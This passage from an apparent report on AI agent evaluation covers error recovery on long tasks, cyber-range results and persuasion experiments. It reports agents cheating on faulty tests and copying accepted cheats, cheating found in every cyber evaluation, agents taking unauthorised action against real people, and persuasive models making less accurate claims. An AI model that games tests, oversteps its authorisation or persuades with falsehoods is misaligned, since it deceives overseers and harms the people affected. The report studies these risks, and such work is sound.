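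These errors came from outside the models, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies. A third task, which tests the use of software tools, gave a similar result with the models' own mistakes. Given 191 histories containing a failed tool call, the trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

The DeepCoder-MT score may be a bit unfair to the trained model because it gives no credit for submitting a rough program early to see which tests fail, even if that is a sensible way to work. This objection applies less to FrozenLake, where the scores take the rest of the run into account. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce this pattern. A training method that assigns credit to individual steps improved the model's moves in ordinary FrozenLake situations as well.

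An agent can recover from an error only if it has turns left. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds) with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them.

| Task | Full number of turns | Base, quarter | Trained, quarter | Base, full | Trained, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
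| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (software tools) | 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (databases) | 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Someone who tested only with the tight turn limit would conclude that the training had achieved nothing. Zhu and colleagues largely fixed the weakness by varying the number of turns during training. In DeepCoder-MT, this raised the trained model's score from 29.2% to 38.1% when it had a quarter of the turns, and didn't hurt its score when it had all of them.

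### Likely actions in unlikely runs

Zhu and colleagues also calculated the negative log probability, under the base model, of each action the two models took on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. It averaged 12.20 nats for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The gap of 1.95 nats means that the base model gave a typical action of the trained model about a seventh of the probability it gave to one of its own. This difference is modest for a string of several tokens, so the trained model was mostly doing things that the base model might also have done.

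Whole runs looked very different. For these, the researchers used the log ratio

Σᵢ [log π_trained(rᵢ | hᵢ) − log π_base(rᵢ | hᵢ)]

where rᵢ is everything the model wrote in turn i and hᵢ is the history before it. The ratio reached about 228 nats for the trained model's successful runs, compared with 26 for the base model's. In other words, the trained model gave its own successful runs roughly 10⁹⁹ times the probability that the base model gave them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training made the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into a complete run.

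This reading is possible, but the ratio can't establish it. The score for single actions leaves out the model's reasoning, while the ratio for whole runs includes it, so a change in how the model phrases its thoughts raises the ratio as much as a change in its decisions does. When the researchers compared runs of similar length, a difference of 185.9 nats remained, which suggests that length is not the main cause but doesn't rule out phrasing. The ratio also measures only the probability of those exact texts. The base model could succeed by writing many other texts, so its chance of success is nowhere near 10⁹⁹ times lower.

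The single-action figures are more useful for judging how well likelihood works as a proxy. The trained model completed more Terminal-Bench tasks than the base model when both had enough attempts and turns, but a tester who looked only at the probability the base model assigned to each action would have seen little sign of this difference.

### Context written by other agents

An agent's history may also contain the work of other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

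Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights, and therefore its next-token loss on any static text, were the same throughout.

Adding a single line stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. Agents therefore seem to treat acceptance as permission, while the code shows them how to pass a test that can't be passed without cheating.

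The habit of cheating mostly depended on the earlier text staying in the agent's context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem and an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with a baseline of 32% among agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, barely above the baseline.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures may not carry over to other settings. Not all models respond this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

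### Do long tasks become impossible?

Self-conditioning, and compounding errors more generally, can suggest that language models will never manage long tasks. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made the pessimistic case in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Sinha and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. If it gets each step right with probability p and repairs no errors, the number is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

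Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a version of this model to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

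where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

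Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from errors. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Either better error correction or a mixture of stronger and weaker people could explain this.

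In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

in which λ sets the time scale and k determines whether the failure rate falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1) during a task. For AI agents k was mostly around 0.6, and for people about 0.37. Taken at face value, an agent that has survived the first hours of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next one.

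An agent's failure rate may appear to fall on longer tasks only because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and fifteen minutes on hard ones, and half of the tasks at every length are easy. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks (45% squared). It actually completes 36%, because almost all of its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

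Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't distinguish these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task help, because two runs will usually have the same result if the outcome depends mainly on which task it is. They often do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Using repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. The five strongest models in METR's older data showed signs of a rise, though these rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rise could mean that errors compound, or just that difficulty for an agent grows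 faster than the time a person needs.

So the curves don't establish whether agents recover from errors. Zhu and colleagues' experiments and transcripts of agent runs provide more direct evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs of an older GPT-4 model with those of a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

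In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing a 40-hour task.

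The claim that compounding errors make long tasks impossible is wrong because it treats the failure rate as fixed. Better models and better recovery can both lower that rate. This is consistent with Ord's formula, in which halving the failure rate doubles the half-life.

Completing a long task doesn't by itself show that an agent recovered from errors. An agent that never corrected an error could still finish a 1,000-step task half the time if it erred on fewer than 0.07% of steps. A task that takes a person a week may take an agent fewer steps than that, since METR notes that agents often write in one go what people write piece by piece. But METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems, and it is hard to see how an agent could do that without correcting itself.

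The exact task lengths are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. The length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is even less certain. Ord points out that two curves that fit the older data about equally well give estimates of this length that differ by a factor of twenty.

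An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. METR's 2025 paper found that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the November results, where models did worse on work that calls for judgment and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A computer usually returns an error message when a command fails, but a person who has stopped believing the agent may still appear to agree with it.

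## Multi-step cyber operations

Suppose someone slips into the lobby of an unfamiliar office building to get a document from a safe on the top floor. Most of the doors are locked, and the intruder can't tell what is behind one without opening it. A key from a drawer on the second floor fits a cupboard on the fifth, but the intruder has to still have it by then. The back stairs turn out to be bricked up, so the intruder has to look for another way, and nobody could have planned the whole route from the lobby.

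An intrusion into a computer network is a closed loop of the same kind. The attacker has to keep track of what earlier steps gained and change course when an approach fails. This is the easiest of the four hazards to test realistically, because evaluators can build a computer network for a model to attack. They also use simpler tests that leave out some or all of the loop.

### From exam questions to whole networks

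The easiest tests to run measure a model's next-token loss on security text or ask it multiple-choice questions about that text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes question-answering as a common way to assess capabilities quickly, with hundreds of questions and automatic scoring. These tests cover knowledge but don't require the model to find out what an unfamiliar machine is running, and multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options.

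A classification test measures whether a model can tell if a piece of code has a security flaw. A score of 90% on such a test is hard to interpret because the test doesn't measure whether the model can check its suspicions. Suppose the model judges 90% of flawed functions and 90% of sound ones correctly, and one function in 1,000 in a real program has a flaw. Out of 1,000 functions, the model will flag about 101, of which at most one is flawed. That is close to useless if the model can only classify code. An agent that can run the program can check all 101 and discard the false alarms, so the same score may be good enough.

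In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets access to a target system and has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The system responds to each action, and a program can check the result. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A challenge usually ends at a point where a real intrusion would continue. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticises such challenges for their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. They also guarantee that there is a flag to find, which a real attacker can't assume.

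A cyber range, the most complete kind of test, is a simulated network that the model has to cross from start to finish. Experts build AISI's ranges as a sequential chain of hosts, services and vulnerabilities. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test breaking in. In mid-2026, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, which means they also didn't test whether a model could avoid being caught.

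### Successive models on AISI's ranges

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

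These averages include both complete and incomplete runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, slightly above the older model's average of 16. Most of its lead came from the three complete runs.

The risk of failure probably varied from step to step. If it had been constant, a 30% completion rate over 32 steps would imply a 3.7% risk at each, and failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They got further than that, probably because most were stopped by a few hard steps or by the token limit.

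AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

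AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted route through. The models received only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

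| Model | Range | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | about 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | |
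| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | |

The first GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch, and its average number of steps from a chart in The Decoder.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was hard to predict from their scores on isolated challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, compared the two. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% on challenges that simulate network attacks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. Someone who saw only these scores would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to solve Zero Energy at least occasionally.

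Two of the three sets had become too easy to separate strong models, although models could still score much higher on the evasion set. Success on one simulated network also did not carry over to another. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones in earlier tests. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned across systems and building their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. Models have little opportunity to work this way in a challenge that ends once they exploit one weakness.

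AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had been running models on its own ranges all year, so reliance on static text doesn't explain the missed forecast. Even interactive tests that measure a capability well can be a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do.

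### The same model with a larger budget

An evaluator can raise a model's cyber score without changing the model, by giving the agent a larger token budget. This budget limits how many tokens the agent may use before the tester stops the run. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments that AISI and Irregular each ran with unusually large budgets on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

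In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

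Next-token loss can't measure this effect, because the model's parameters are the same at both budgets. In AISI's example, the loss would be the same whether the model succeeded 5% or 30% of the time.

The effect is greatest on long tasks. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. The token count grew as human time raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. One recent model could complete cyber tasks about 40 minutes long with 80% reliability at 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 4 hours long at 50 million.

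The apparent speed of progress depends on the token budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models from the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Many older models levelled off early. According to AISI, they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead, so longer runs mostly added cost without improving results. Extra tokens also help less where an agent can't check its own work. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model levelled off within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a cap on turns or time can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that a model has reached its limit.

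An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 3 in 10, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true on a range without defenders but may not be elsewhere. The cost is unlikely to deter attackers. The Decoder reports that a range test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

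### Why a run failed

A success rate does not show why runs fail, so Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, placed checkpoints along simulated security tasks. They designed their main task to test whether an agent can retain information and use it later. The agent has to find a particular value among several network services, complete 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value to reach the final result.

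Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. Flash found the value it had to remember in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of them. Its low success rate is therefore weak evidence of poor memory, since in nine of its ten failures it never found the value.

In the transcripts of failed runs, Flash tended to keep trying one kind of service when the information it needed was available through another. To test whether this caused the failures, Shao and colleagues used 92 new versions of the task. For each version, they gave the agent a short hint about which service was which in one run, and an uninformative message of the same length in another. The hint did not reveal the value or where to find it.

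In the 87 usable pairs of runs, Flash found the value 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% without it. Only one run found the value in 32 of the pairs, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. If the hint had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million. Across all versions of the experiment, Flash finished the task in 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the value.

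The researchers then repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. It found the value in 90 of 91 runs without the hint, but in only 72 of 91 with it. Finding the value no longer meant success, because the model completed only 90 of the 249 runs in which it did so. Without the hint, it completed 44% of its runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor.

Shao and colleagues did not establish why the newer model failed in the later stages. They gave both models the same limits, including a cap of 1,024 tokens per response, and these limits may have suited one model better than the other. The result covers one artificial task and two models from one company, so it is not evidence that newer models are worse at hacking in general.

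Where a model fails matters to anyone who wants a simpler substitute for the full task. Recall was rarely the obstacle for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so testing whether it could recall a value from prepared text would have missed its usual problem, even though that test is a natural choice for a task meant to measure the reuse of information. Checkpoints show where a model gets stuck, though the next model may get stuck somewhere else. Researchers also use checkpoints to estimate success rates too low to observe directly.

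Two of the researchers' other tasks had problems that the success rate alone would not have revealed. One was meant to test whether agents recover when their preferred strategy fails, but all 30 runs succeeded, so the task could not distinguish between the models. The other was meant to compare how agents respond when a retry gives a second unclear result. None of the 20 runs reached that point, because the agents generally switched strategy after the first unclear result.

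### Faults in the tests

Interactive tests can go wrong in ways that tests on a file of text can't. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), representatives of eight countries and the European Commission worked on methods for testing agents and treated the models' scores as secondary. Few public tests for agents existed, so for the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they had to adapt some tests written for chatbots. They changed questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions to do it, and gave the agent tools for the task.

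The tools only simulated their effects, which prevented accidents but made the tests less realistic. Some of the original tests had used a language model to simulate the tools. This is flexible, but the same action could get a different response each time, so Seah and colleagues wrote fixed responses by hand to make the comparisons fair. Those responses set the environment's probabilities in the success formula, and different ones could have changed the scores.

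An agent passed the tests of malicious requests by refusing, but a capability test has to distinguish refusal from inability. For Zero Energy, AISI therefore used models with their safeguards disabled.

A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login credentials. Their success therefore shows what they can do from inside a network, but gives less evidence about how they would get in.

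An agent may also pass an automatic check by cheating, without having the skill that the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

The tests also quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that agents from Armadin, a company that sells attack testing by AI agents, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to co-founder David Slater. By late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks useless. Its agents had extra training and human expertise, so this result doesn't show what a model does unaided. But AISI had the same problem with its private tasks. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours every time, and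 GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

### The case for cheaper scores

Of the four hazards, multi-step cyber operations should be the one where a score that is easier to obtain is most likely to predict success. A program can usually check whether an agent has captured the flag or controls the network, which gives researchers many clear outcomes to fit a prediction to. The environment is software, so researchers can test each model on an identical copy. Much of the work is programming, so general programming skill carries over.

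The trends fit this view. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Any two abilities that improve steadily will look related, whatever the cause, so this doesn't show that one model's coding score predicts its cyber score. Still, a forecaster could have estimated the pace of cyber progress about right from the software trend alone.

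For a while, performance on isolated challenges also partly predicted performance on the ranges. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Only the first two had completed The Last Ones by then. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, but ten runs each are far too few to rank them. The cheaper isolated tasks separated the two stronger models from the two weaker ones, which made them useful for screening. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the isolated challenges in Irregular's comparison had lost much of this predictive power.

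Testers might also be able to predict an agent's success rate at large token budgets from runs at small ones, if the rate rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the budget. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. The increase must eventually slow because the rate can't exceed 100%, and testers can't extrapolate from small budgets if no run solves the task.

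All these predictions use agents' scores, so they don't show whether next-token loss would predict as well, although researchers have begun to screen coding agents by the likelihoods that base models assign to text. Loss has an advantage over the cyber benchmarks because it can keep improving after a model has solved every task in a set. But predicting from loss alone would require a separate curve for each budget and each way of running the agent.

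### From capability to risk

A model that can cross a simulated network is not necessarily a danger to real ones. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy for intruders. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Unlike most organisations' networks, Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services or real users. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

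A criminal would face further obstacles. The public versions of these models have safeguards, and their developers monitor use. The criminal would also first have to get into the network, and then they would have to avoid or outpace its defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

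Other differences between the test and real attacks make the result an underestimate. AISI calls it a floor and expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

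For attackers who don't care which company they breach, the share of networks a model can get through matters more than the average difficulty. Suppose a model could get through one network in fifty. An attacker who tried 500 would expect ten successes. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the attempts would cost $84,000. Defenders who detect and block such attempts early would reduce the number of successes, even against the same model.

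The obstacles may also be temporary. Haigh expects capabilities like those of the Astra models to reach open-weight models during 2027, and developers can't monitor what people do with models they run on their own machines. Harm also doesn't always require an attacker. In 2026, AISI discovered during a routine cyber evaluation that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

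## Persuasion

Researchers who study persuasion have to ask people what they think or watch how they act, because they can't inspect a belief the way an evaluator can inspect a network to find out whether an agent controls it.

Persuasion is a change in a person's belief or action that a communication causes, and the cause is the hard part to establish, because people's answers also shift when they think again, lose interest or guess what the researchers are hoping for. Researchers therefore pick people at random to receive the persuasive message, keep the others as a control group, and compare the two:

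persuasive effect = average attitude afterwards in the treatment group − average attitude afterwards in the control group

On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is in percentage points. If the treatment group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points, whether everyone moved by 8 or one person in ten moved by 80.

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic asked people to rate their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rate it again. As a control, it used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and almost nobody changed their answer. Random clicking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the changes on other claims. But the control may not rule out politeness, because someone who would politely move a point on the regulation of AI companions might not do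 so on the freezing point of water.

### The same text and different readers

A town council might send out a leaflet arguing that a new bus lane will shorten journeys. The leaflet may persuade a commuter but not a shopkeeper who is worried about where delivery vans will stop. A model's next-token loss on the leaflet is the same whoever reads it.

The leaflet could move two readers in opposite directions. Suppose it cites an expert report in favour of the lane, and both readers start out 50% confident that the lane will work. One trusts the council and thinks such a report is three times as likely to appear if the lane will work as if it won't, so this reader's confidence rises to 75%. The other suspects that the council pays for favourable reports mainly when a scheme is bad, and thinks the report is half as likely to appear if the lane will work as if it won't, so this reader's confidence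 falls to 33%. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia discuss models of this kind and argue that effective persuasion requires people to come closer to agreeing on the background assumptions they use to weigh evidence.

Language models tend to give high probability to the arguments people make most often, but a likely argument may not be effective, because the reader may have already heard and rejected it.

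### A single message

A single written message is a hard case for the view that persuasion depends on interaction. The model writes 200 words and has no exchange with the reader. Because the text is fixed before anyone reads it, a score computed from the text might be enough to measure how persuasive it is.

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues, and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 participants. They also looked for features of the text that would explain why some models were more persuasive than others. The only reliable predictor was whether the model had completed the task, meaning that it wrote legibly, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language did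 not reliably predict persuasiveness.

The effect also depended heavily on the issue. A model of average size moved people by 5.8 points, but the standard deviation across issues was 2.3 points, so on roughly a third of issues the average effect would be below 3.5 or above 8.1 points. Messages about veterans' healthcare moved people much more than messages about affirmative action. In the formula for a success rate, a single message is a run with one action and one response, and that response still comes from the reader.

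Persuasiveness rose by about 0.9 points with each doubling of a model's parameters. Going from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters therefore helps as much as going from 70 billion to 140 billion, a pattern the researchers describe as sharply diminishing returns. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

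When the researchers adjusted for whether a model had completed the task, larger models' advantage in persuasion shrank and was no longer significant. They had not planned this analysis, but it gives a plausible reason for a ceiling on persuasiveness, since the best models already had perfect scores for task completion. The ceiling would apply only to single messages from models not trained to persuade.

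### What a conversation adds

In a conversation, the shopkeeper can say that deliveries are the problem, and the model can switch from journey times to loading bays. The largest test of how much adapting to the person adds is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues and 19 models, 17 of them used to study the effect of scale. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view. The treatment group then exchanged two to ten turns with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

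Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. With GPT-4o, conversation shifted people's views 2.9 points more than a message did, and with GPT-4.5 it shifted them 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Answering objections may not be the whole reason the conversations were more persuasive. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so people also got more material than a 200-word message can hold. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the conversations with essays of the same length.

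The researchers also gave some models personal information about the participant, such as their starting attitude and their reasons for it, and in some cases their age, education and politics. This added only 0.4 points, so a model gains little from being given this information before the conversation starts. A person's particular objection may still matter, because it can come up during the conversation, as when the shopkeeper mentions deliveries, which he or she will probably do anyway.

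### Gains in persuasion without a change in loss

The table compares the study's main gains. Most of the starting effects come from the accepted version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| What changed | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Does pretraining loss change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | No |
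| A second model picks each reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | No |
| A second model picks each reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | No |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | No |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 | No |

The row for GPT-4o compares versions from August 2024 and March 2025, and assumes that they differ only in post-training, as the researchers believe.

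Among open models that the researchers gave the same post-training, a tenfold increase in computing power made models 1.8 points more persuasive. The researchers didn't measure loss, but loss falls steadily with computing power, so ranking these models by loss would probably have put them in roughly the right order of persuasiveness. Among models with their developers' own post-training, which are the ones most people talk to, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.2 to 1.9.

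Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, ten times the computing power would lower loss by about 11%. The predicted gain in persuasion from that increase in computing power is smaller than the gain from prompting the model to use facts and evidence, which doesn't change the model.

Letting a second model pick the replies also leaves the persuader unchanged. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted how far a person's belief would change given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least twelve possible replies and the reward model chose the most promising one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

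The researchers also fine-tuned the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which trained the models to give higher probability to replies like those that had worked. The models became only 0.3 points more persuasive, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that some of the conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so they were not good examples to copy.

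### More claims and less accuracy

Of eight prompts, the one asking for facts and evidence made the model most persuasive. Prompts to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

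The claims also became less accurate. An automatic fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. When prompted for facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

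When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. The inaccuracy probably arises because a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. But people in the conversation still hear the false claims, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination of conditions.

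### Rankings that depend on the prompt

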